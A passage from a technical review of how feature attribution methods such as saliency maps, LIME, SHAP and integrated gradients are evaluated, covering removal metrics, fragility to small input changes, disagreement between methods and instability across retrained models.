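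The same doubt applies to benchmarks with planted answers. If the planted object is conspicuous, a method that responds to edges or bright pixels will score well without describing the network. This may partly explain Zhou and colleagues' most encouraging results, which came from SHAP on watermarks with large lettering. Clark and colleagues want benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background. They also cite GECOBench, a 2025 benchmark of texts with controlled gender, as further evidence that attribution methods give importance to features outside the planted answer. The problem therefore probably affects text as well as images.

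### Removing the highest-scoring features

Most real datasets have no planted answer, so researchers often test an attribution by removing its highest-scoring features and measuring how the model's output changes. A deletion curve plots the output as features are removed one at a time, from the highest score down. A good ranking should make the output drop quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve plots the output as features are added to a blank input in the same order, and a larger area is better.

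For text, researchers often use two simpler measures. Let $T$ be the set of top-scoring words, for example the top 10%. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T \text{ alone})$$

A high comprehensiveness score means that the prediction depended on the chosen words. For sufficiency, despite the name, a low score is better, because it means that the chosen words alone nearly reproduce the output.

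The model $f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c$ outputs 0.9 when all three features are 1. Suppose that removing a feature sets it to 0. Suppose also that one attribution ranks the features correctly and another ranks them in reverse. Removing the features in the correct order gives outputs of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.17.

| Measure | Ranking a, b, c | Ranking c, b, a | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, average output | 0.17 | 0.43 | lower |
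| Insertion, average output | 0.73 | 0.47 | higher |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature | 0.5 | 0.1 | higher |
| Sufficiency of the top feature | 0.4 | 0.8 | lower |

The correct ranking scores best on all four measures, as it should for a model that adds up its features. The measures become unreliable when features interact. Zhou and colleagues point out that for OR at (1, 1), a deletion test treats whichever input is removed first as useless. If an attribution names $a$ as the top feature, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0 for OR and both 1 for AND. OR therefore gets the worst possible score on comprehensiveness and the best on sufficiency, while AND gets the reverse. These scores describe the functions correctly but don't measure the quality of the attribution, since $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable in both functions and no ranking could have done better.

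The measures also favour methods that resemble them. The comprehensiveness of a single feature equals its occlusion score, so no method can beat occlusion with the same baseline on that measure. The measures also contradict the linear benchmark from Haufe's group on suppressors. In the earlier example $x_1 - x_2$, setting the suppressor $x_2$ to 0 moves the output from 1 to 4. A removal test therefore rewards an attribution for giving $x_2$ a large score, whereas the benchmark penalises it, so a method cannot do well on both.

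### Masked inputs and retrained models

Removing a feature from an input means replacing it with something else, and the new input may be unlike anything in the training data. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of masking pixels. Replacing them with the average colour creates sharp edges and hardly changes pixels that were close to the average. Random noise destroys more of the content but makes the image even less like the training data. Blurring avoids sharp edges but may leave enough content for the network to recognise. A drop in the output can therefore mean that the masked feature was important or that the masked image was too unlike the training data.

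Masking fewer pixels helps somewhat. Gevaert and colleagues masked at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion test and compared every method with a map of random scores. If masking the 15% of pixels that a method ranks highest lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4, but masking a random 15% lowers it to 0.5, most of the drop has nothing to do with the ranking. This control is imperfect because random pixels are scattered across the image, while many attribution methods select compact patches, and the two kinds of mask may disrupt a network's output to different degrees. A developer could train the network on partly masked images so that masks no longer disrupt its output, but the test would then apply to that network, not to one trained normally.

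Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove And Retrain) in 2019 to deal with the problem of unfamiliar masks. The researcher masks the top-scoring pixels in every image, trains a new network on the masked images so that masks are familiar to it, and records how far the accuracy falls. A large fall counts in favour of the attribution method.

But the new network isn't the one the attribution described. Zhou and colleagues imagine two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that predict the label equally well, and a model that uses only $x_1$. A correct attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. When $x_1$ is removed, the retrained model switches to $x_2$ and is as accurate as before, so the correct attribution scores badly on ROAR. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason, because they think it measures how informative the features are in the data, not how much a particular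 model uses them. Measuring informativeness is sometimes useful. A hospital that wants to stop collecting some laboratory tests would retrain its model without them anyway, and would want to know how much accuracy it would lose.

Another flaw in retraining is that the mask itself can give away the answer. If an attribution method marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7, and the researcher paints them all in one flat colour, the painted area still has the shape of a 7. A network trained on such images can learn to recognise that shape, so its accuracy stays high and the method gets a low score for having marked the digit precisely. A method that marked a shapeless patch covering the digit would score better, because painting over the patch would remove the same strokes without leaving their outline. Gevaert and colleagues make the general point that the position or shape of a masked region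 can remain informative after retraining.

### Metrics that rank methods differently

In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues reported that these tests often disagree on which methods are good, although they should agree if they all measure faithfulness. They also found that the scores depend strongly on details such as whether masked pixels are filled with zeros or with noise. Gevaert and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with over a dozen attribution methods, about as many metrics and eight image datasets, from handwritten digits to large photographs. They scored 256 correctly classified images from each dataset.

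Besides deletion and insertion, their metrics included sensitivity-$n$, from Ancona and colleagues. It removes random groups of $n$ pixels and checks whether the sum of a group's scores correlates with the resulting drop in the output. This tests the whole map, while deletion tests only the top of the ranking. Another metric was the number of pixels that had to be removed before the predicted class changed.

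Most pairs of metrics had low correlations. The choice of mask also mattered, though less than the choice of metric. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, deletion scores computed with a constant colour and with random noise had a rank correlation of 0.85, but for insertion scores it was only 0.54. Gevaert and colleagues conclude, like Tomsett and colleagues, that the metrics probably measure different properties of a map.

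Noise could explain part of the disagreement. If only half of the variation in each of two metrics is signal, their correlation can't be much above 0.5 even when they measure the same thing. Sensitivity-$n$ is especially noisy on large photographs, because 100 random groups are a tiny sample of the possible groups among 50,000 pixels. A version that removes whole segments of the image gave much steadier results. Low correlations make it unsafe to choose a method by a single metric, but they alone don't prove that there are several kinds of faithfulness.

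The rankings were also unstable within a single metric. Gevaert and colleagues measured how consistently each metric ranked the methods across images, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Most metrics scored low. The order could also reverse between datasets. DeepSHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that takes much more computation, scored better than DeepLIFT on most ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but worse on most handwritten digits by almost every metric. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the data, the network and the metric.

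Impact coverage, one of the two most consistent metrics, uses a kind of planted answer. It places an adversarial patch, a small picture designed to change the network's prediction, on the photograph and measures how well the top-scoring pixels overlap with the patch. This test has a firmer basis than deletion because the patch is known to have caused the change. But the network may have reacted to only a few of the patch's pixels, and then a precise map would score poorly. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM did tend to do better on this test than methods that score individual pixels, while the order was often reversed on deletion. Adversarial patches are also full of sharp contrasts, so Gevaert and colleagues warn that a method could do well just by highlighting high-contrast regions, as an edge detector would.

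They recommend that developers run several metrics on their own data and network, and test statistically whether a method beats a random map or a stronger baseline such as an edge detector. Removal tests are most trustworthy when the same removal will happen in real use. If a company plans to blur faces and number plates in street photographs before feeding them to a network, blurring them in the test produces exactly the inputs the network will have to handle, and the change in its output is the effect the company wants to measure.

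## Small changes to the input

Masking 15% of an image is a large change, and the test relies on it lowering the model's output. Other researchers change the input so slightly that the prediction stays the same, and they find that the attribution often changes anyway.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified correctly. They changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see, and compared the maps from the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT before and after. When they moved every pixel up or down by 8 at random, the two maps for each method shared, on average, fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. Changes they deliberately searched for had a much larger effect. For a photograph of a trailer truck, such changes moved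 the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck, while the network still predicted "trailer truck".

The random changes left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact. Comparing only the top 1,000 pixels makes the damage look worse than it was, because those pixels are only about 2% of the image, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of them, and pixels with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. The deliberate changes are more serious because they changed which part of the image a user would look at. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

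Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that a faint change to an image can even produce a map chosen in advance. For example, they altered photographs of dogs to produce the maps of cat photographs. They tested six attribution methods, including guided backpropagation and a form of LRP, using 100 images for each method on VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

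### Curvature

In a linear model the gradient is the same at every input, so no change to the input can affect it. In other models it varies, and the second derivatives of the output, which together form the Hessian matrix, give its rate of change. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this into a bound. If the norm of the Hessian is at most $H^*$ everywhere, and a path of length $\ell$ leads from $x$ to $x'$, then

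$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x') \rVert \le H^* \, \ell$$

A function of one input shows how little the output has to move. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10 \cos(1000x)$$

The added term never exceeds 0.01, so a graph of $f$ looks like a straight line. But the slope falls from its maximum of 11 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of −9 at $x = 0.00314$, while the output rises by only 0.003. The second derivative reaches 10,000, so the bound on the change in slope over this distance is 31, compared with an actual change of 20.

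A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the borders between regions. The output is continuous across these borders, which explains how a gradient map can change when the output hardly does.

Ghorbani and colleagues also blame the number of features. They consider a model $g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is a curved function. Changing each of $d$ features by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts $w \cdot x$ by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the weights are equally large and their squares add up to 1, the shift is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so an image with 100 times as many pixels allows a shift ten times as large. The argument is incomplete because the shift multiplies every feature's gradient in this model by the same factor, and Ghorbani and colleagues rescale their maps to a fixed total, so the map wouldn't change. Changing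 the *ranking* requires a model in which different units respond to different features. They did find that maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were more stable than those for ImageNet photographs, which fits the argument, but the two experiments also used different networks.

### Whether instability is an error

The slopes of 11 and −9 in the sine example are both correct. Similarly, Ghorbani and colleagues say that the gradient correctly measures their network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the maps differ because the network is fragile. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, also blame the network's jagged decision boundaries more than the attribution methods.

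A function doesn't have to be jagged for this to happen. The earlier example $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, has a single kink. At (1, 1.01) the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and at (1.01, 1) it is the reverse. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same scores. The inputs are almost identical and the output is exactly 1 at both, but each attribution correctly assigns all the credit to the number that determines the output. An attribution that stayed the same could not show this change. Shapley values, for example, are one half each at both points, so they don't show which number is smaller.

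*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that researchers should separate the stability of an attribution from the robustness of the network, and proposes a measure that accounts for how similar the outputs are. The measure helps when a small change to the input also changes the output, but it doesn't settle the case of the minimum, where the attributions should differ even though the outputs are equal.

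How useful a correct slope is depends on how far the user wants to move the input, as with the loan applicant's raise. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. In the sine example, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.0001 raises the output by 0.0011, as the exact slope of 11 predicts, whereas a smoothed slope of 1 predicts a rise of only 0.0001. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by about 0.5, which is close to what the smoothed slope predicts, while the exact slope predicts a rise of 5.5, about 11 times too large.

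In this example, stability and faithfulness therefore conflict for very small changes and agree for larger ones. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, doesn't increase its infidelity.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, make a similar distinction based on what the explanation is for. A developer debugging a network may want to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise that matters only for that image. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the network uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the network.

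### Two networks with identical outputs

In the cases above, the function had a different slope at the second input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, kept the function the same and changed only how the computer stores the image. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. If a unit in that layer computes $w \cdot x + b$ and the new input is $x + m$, its new constant is $b - w \cdot m$. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

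The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps for the two networks. The one-pixel model $f = 2x$, with 0 for black and 1 for white, shows why. After the shift, black is −1, white is 0, and the model becomes $f = 2\tilde{x} + 2$. Gradient times input scores a white pixel 2 before the shift and 0 after, and a black pixel 0 before and −2 after.

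The baseline caused the maps to differ, because zero no longer meant black after the uniform shift. Zero had also stopped meaning black when Clark and colleagues inverted the colours of their photographs. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest value in the data as the baseline for integrated gradients, the maps matched again. They then replaced the uniform shift with a checkerboard pattern, and the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried.

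The user can also avoid that failure by adding the same pattern to the baseline, which leaves the difference $x - x'$ and the scores unchanged. This fix doesn't work for gradient times input because its formula has no baseline. SmoothGrad had the same result, pass or fail, as the method it was averaging.

Passing the test is weak evidence of quality. Guided backpropagation passes because it depends only on the weights and on which units are active, which are the same in both networks.

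### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so the curvature bound doesn't apply to them directly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured the stability of these and other methods with a local version of the Lipschitz condition. For an input $x$ they look for the nearby input $x'$ that gives the largest ratio

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

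On a toy problem with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable scores for a linear classifier, but their scores for a two-layer neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. On handwritten digits, the scores from all the methods changed under small perturbations that barely affected the predicted probability, and LIME's changed the most. On a photograph of a bull mastiff, a nearly invisible change moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that methods like LIME, which query the model on altered inputs, are less stable than gradient-based ones.

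The size of this difference is uncertain. The paper's search tried 200 nearby inputs for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run, so it may have missed larger ratios for those two. But LIME and the usual versions of SHAP draw random samples, and the paper doesn't separate this randomness from the effect of changing the input. If a score varies by 0.01 from run to run, two inputs that are 0.1 apart give a ratio of 0.1, and two inputs that are 0.001 apart give a ratio of 10, even if the exact score is constant.

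Random sampling alone can change an explanation substantially. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) generated 100 explanations of one prediction by a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 random samples and chose the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. The test used a single patient's record, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

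LIME often picks features one at a time, choosing the one most correlated with whatever the model $g$ has not yet explained. When two features have nearly equal correlations, the random samples decide which one wins. Zhou, Hooker and Wang therefore test whether the leader would probably win again with fresh samples. If the test gives a p-value $p$ after $n$ samples and the user wants $\alpha$, the number needed is about

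$$n' = n \left( \frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p} \right)^2$$

where $Z_p$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. With $n = 1000$, $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this comes to about 3,800 samples. If two features really are equally important, no number is enough, and the program needs an upper limit. It would then be more accurate to report a tie than to pick a winner.

Kernel SHAP has the same problem. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran it 250 times on one prediction from census data and found that nearly all of its error was random variation rather than systematic bias. The variance falls roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They reduced the variance by pairing each random set of features with the set of all remaining features, and they also show how to estimate the remaining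 uncertainty during a run. For text, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that with 25 to 200 samples, word rankings from two runs had an average correlation of only 0.16. More samples made the rankings more stable.

LIME's inconsistency between runs is harder to fix for larger networks. Most of LIME's running time goes into querying the model, and *BayLIME* (2020) points out that the practical way to save time with a slow deep model is to make fewer queries, which makes the runs less consistent. The attributions then get worse because each query takes longer, even if the function is no harder to explain.

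Fixing the random seed makes every run give the same answer, but it also repeats the same sampling error. According to *OptiLIME* (2020), replacing the random samples with training examples near the input gives stable results but can approximate the model badly where there are few examples.

Measuring the noise is safer. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares the effect of changing the data encoding with the variation between random seeds, using 1,500 samples for Kernel SHAP and 5,000 for LIME on data with 12 features. With enough samples, the noise can be small. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), the variance between repeated runs of Kernel SHAP was 0.007, about a twentieth of the variance between models. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, gave the same result on every run.

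### Bounds for removal-based methods

Without sampling error, methods that remove features have a stability guarantee that the gradient lacks. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For Shapley values and occlusion with $d$ features, they prove that

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \le 2\sqrt{d} \; L \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

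when the method fills in missing features from a fixed baseline or by marginal removal. The guarantee requires only that the *output* doesn't change too fast, whereas the gradient needs a limit on curvature. In the sine example the steepest slope is 11, so a removal-based score can change by at most 22 per unit of distance. For the gradient the corresponding number is 10,000. Occlusion with a baseline of 0 gives $f(x)$ itself, which never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01.

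Conditional removal replaces $L$ by $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest size of the output and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones. If the features are independent, $M$ is 0. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the formula for $M$ gives about 5. With $L = B = 1$, the factor then rises from 1 to about 11. Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but it can make the scores less stable when features are nearly copies of each other.

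These are worst-case limits, and Lin and colleagues describe them as conservative. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, $2\sqrt{d}$ is already 448, and $L$ is hard to compute for a realistic network. The assumption also fails for random forests, whose output jumps at every split in a tree. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used random forests in several of their tests of LIME and SHAP, so the instability they found in those tests doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem also doesn't prevent people from building models whose explanations mislead an auditor.

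### Smoothing and flatter networks

The simplest remedy for gradients is to average them over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. In the sine example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a slope of 1 everywhere, but with 0.001 the slope still ranges from about −5 to 7. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's scores change by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance between inputs, where $G$ is the largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this limit, but the scores then describe a smoother version of the model.

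SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2019 that a single pass is enough if the user replaces each ReLU by a rounded version called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta u}\big)$$

Replacing each ReLU with a softplus unit smooths out the sharp kink when $\beta$ is small, because the second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$. For a single ReLU unit, this is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular bell-shaped noise. With $\beta$ around 1, the smoothed maps recovered much of the original explanation from manipulated photographs. However, these maps are computed on an altered copy of the network. For an input of 0, a softplus unit with $\beta = 1$ outputs 0.69 and a ReLU outputs 0, so the user should check that the copy still makes similar predictions.

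Lim and colleagues look for one map that preserves the predicted class across many noisy copies of the image. They find that maps with fewer highlighted features are more stable but leave out some of what the network uses for the original image.

A developer who can retrain the network can make it flatter. In a 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues combined softplus units with weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) and a direct penalty on the Hessian. They added faint random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images and measured the correlation between the maps before and after the noise was added.

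| Method | Ordinary network | Flatter network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP ($z^+$ rule) | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Moderate weight decay also improved the network's accuracy, but strong weight decay reduced it drastically, and strong curvature penalties reduced it too. Retraining doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing network, because the new maps describe a different one.

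The two most stable methods in the table are guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ version of LRP, which gave almost the same map for every class in the earlier tests. Their stability comes at least partly from ignoring the later layers. A high correlation alone doesn't show that a method explains the model, because a program that produced the same map for every photograph would have a correlation of 1.

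Recent claims of improved stability need the same caution. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a version of integrated gradients about 90 times as stable as the next-best method under deliberately chosen changes to ImageNet photographs, but that figure alone does not show whether the scores are right.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) checks both properties. It trains vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, to keep their attributions consistent when the image is flipped or otherwise transformed, then tests the maps with insertion and deletion. Stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for one network and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, and accuracy fell slightly.

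## Disagreement between methods and between retrained models

Attributions for the same input can also change when someone uses another method or retrains the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution in their work at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree.

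Twenty-four participants did not count different numbers alone as disagreement, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value aren't directly comparable. Participants did count it as disagreement when two methods named different top features (21 people), gave them opposite signs (19) or ranked them differently (18). Sixteen also compared particular features, such as salary and credit score.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model refused a loan, and each ranks four features by the size of their scores:

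| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debt (+) | debt (−) |
| 2 | income (−) | age (+) |
| 3 | age (+) | income (−) |
| 4 | savings (−) | savings (−) |

Four of the measures use only the top $k$ features (here, the top three), while the other two use a set of features the user chooses (here, all four features).

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top threes | 3 of 3 |
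| Sign agreement | shared top features with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | shared top features with the same rank | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared top features with the same sign and rank | 0 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 5 of 6 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 0.8 |

The same two explanations can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the measure, so an agreement score means little without the name of the measure and the score expected by chance. When two random rankings of $d$ features are compared on their top $k$ features, the average feature agreement is $k/d$ and the average rank agreement is $1/d$. For the top five of seven features, chance gives a feature agreement of 0.71.

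### Six methods on tables, text and photographs

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They trained four types of model on each of two tabular datasets: COMPAS, which has seven features of criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has twenty features of loan applicants. They also used one network for news sentences and one for photographs. They raised the number of random samples until the scores settled, so sampling error explains little of the disagreement.

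| Model | Data | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | both tables | similar to the neural network's, or weaker |
| Neural network with four hidden layers | both tables | on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants |
| Random forest and boosted trees | both tables | similar for the two, with only LIME and Kernel SHAP compared |
| LSTM, a network that reads text word by word | news sentences | rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods |
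| ResNet-18, an image network | photographs | rank correlation 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP on image segments, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels |

The methods disagree about logistic regression because some measure slopes and others measure contributions, as in the worked example $3a + 2b$. Opacity can't be the cause, since logistic regression is a linear model with a fixed curve applied to its output. On COMPAS, the two slope methods, gradient and SmoothGrad, consistently agreed with each other, as did the two contribution methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Neither slope method agreed with either contribution method.

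Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity, and illustrate this by comparing logistic regression with a neural network. Their evidence is thin. The tree models can't extend the comparison because they have no gradients, which leaves only one pair of methods. ResNet-18 was much larger than the network used for tabular data, yet LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on it, probably because a photograph has only a few segments to rank. The number of features also affects the measures of agreement. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, but so was the agreement expected by chance (0.05 against 0.14).

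### How practitioners choose

In a separate survey, 25 people (24 according to the paper's introduction), about half of them from universities, each compared five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are usually used for tabular data (23%). People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations, so they may reject an attribution that exposes a surprising fault in the model and prefer one that hides it.

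Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreement in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving it, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% without a principled method therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Different questions and different baselines

Much of this disagreement can arise without either method being wrong. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, sort the methods by what they measure. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Gradient times input and LRP measure contributions relative to a reference built into the method, usually zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT let the user choose the reference, and the Shapley-based methods compare with the average over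 the data.

One of their simulations includes two features that both raise the output by 1 per unit. The first, $x_1$, averages 0 and the second, $x_2$, averages 2. For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2.5$, a perfect model gets these scores:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 1 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of averages | 1 | 0.5 |

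The two baselines rank the features in opposite order, but the scores of $x_2$ under them differ by exactly 2 in every case, so across many cases their correlation is 1. Koenen and Wright therefore judge methods by this kind of correlation. They trained 200 networks for each setting on data with 12 features whose effects simply add up, and compared each feature's scores with its true effects in 1,000 test cases. When they rescaled the features to a mean of 0, most contribution methods correlated strongly with the truth. Gradient times input did worse on nonlinear effects. The gradient's correlation was around zero, which is unsurprising because the slope of a linear effect is the same in every case.

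The gradient did very well on a different task, picking out the 10 features that mattered from a set of 20. A useless feature has a slope near zero in every case. Ranking by contribution can place a useful feature below a useless one, because a useful feature's contribution is near zero whenever its value is close to the baseline. Integrated gradients with a baseline of averages had this problem, while Shapley-based methods, which use many baselines, mostly avoided it.

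Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Their simulations can't establish this in general because they contain no interactions or correlated features. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients and Shapley values disagreed even when they used the same baseline. High correlations across many cases also don't help someone who sees a single explanation and reads off the top features, as the data scientists in the interviews do. That person needs to know which baseline the method used.

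### Training a model so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. During training they reward it for agreement between the gradient $E_1$ and integrated gradients $E_2$:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\, \ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda \big[ \mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1-\mu)\, p(E_1, E_2) \big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $s$ is the rank correlation of the two attributions, and $p$ is the ordinary correlation of their scores. A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to agreement. The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, but minimising that expression would reward disagreement.

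They tested this on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California Housing, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the pairwise rank agreement of the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On Electricity, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On all three datasets, the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

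Methods could also agree because they had all become uninformative. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data and counted how often a random feature ranked in the top five. For LIME on Electricity, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1%, so at least this kind of error didn't increase.

The networks trained for consensus were closer to linear, but when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear by weight decay alone, agreement hardly improved. The worked example $3a + 2b$ suggests why. It is perfectly linear, but the gradient and integrated gradients ranked its two features in opposite order. With $30a + 2b$, both methods rank $a$ first. Consensus training may therefore work partly by making some features dominate. That may be acceptable in a new model, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing one, and two methods that agree can still share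 a fault.

### Retraining with another seed

Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and changing it produces a different network, often with about the same accuracy. The correct attribution scores for the two networks can differ, as they did for the models $f = a$ and $f = b$ under marginal removal in the copied-feature example.

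Image networks with different starting weights give different saliency maps, according to a 2023 study by Woerl and colleagues cited in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025). Ye and Farnia trained two copies of ResNet-50, a larger image network, on separate halves of the ImageNet training photographs. The two copies' gradient maps for the same test photograph shared, on average, only about 57 of their 500 highest-scoring pixels, compared with about five for two random maps. The copies differed in their training photographs as well as their random seeds.

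For tabular data, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on breast cancer records with 30 features and ranked each network's features by their average absolute Kernel SHAP score. They called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. Of the 435 pairs, 380 (87%) were unstable. When they explained one network 20 times with different random reference data, only 47 pairs (11%) were unstable, so noise in Kernel SHAP isn't the main cause. But the 20 networks differed in their split into training and test data as well as in their random seed. In the same experiment with boosted trees, 162 pairs were unstable, but only 102 were when they kept the data fixed, so the different splits may also have inflated the figure for networks.

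### Why no ranking fits every model

Caraker and colleagues prove that this instability can't always be eliminated. They consider three requirements for a ranking of features. The ranking must be faithful to the model, placing feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's score for $j$ is higher. It must be stable, meaning that it is the same for every model that training might produce. It must also have no ties.

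The proof assumes that training can produce two models that order some pair of features differently. Suppose one model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income. A ranking without ties must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Whichever order it uses, the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models.

How widely the result applies depends mostly on how often its assumption holds. It holds for features that play interchangeable roles in the data, provided the training procedure treats them alike. Each order is then equally likely, and two training runs disagree about the order half the time. Correlation alone isn't enough. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between boosted-tree models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so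 in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In a dataset of real loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. The claim in the preprint's abstract that such rankings are impossible whenever features are collinear is therefore too broad.

Boosted trees make the mechanism easy to see. Such a model adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. If the first tree happens to split on income, it uses up much of the information that income shares with debt, and later trees have less reason to use debt. For features with correlation $\rho$, Caraker and colleagues derive the ratio of the larger score to the smaller one:

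$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

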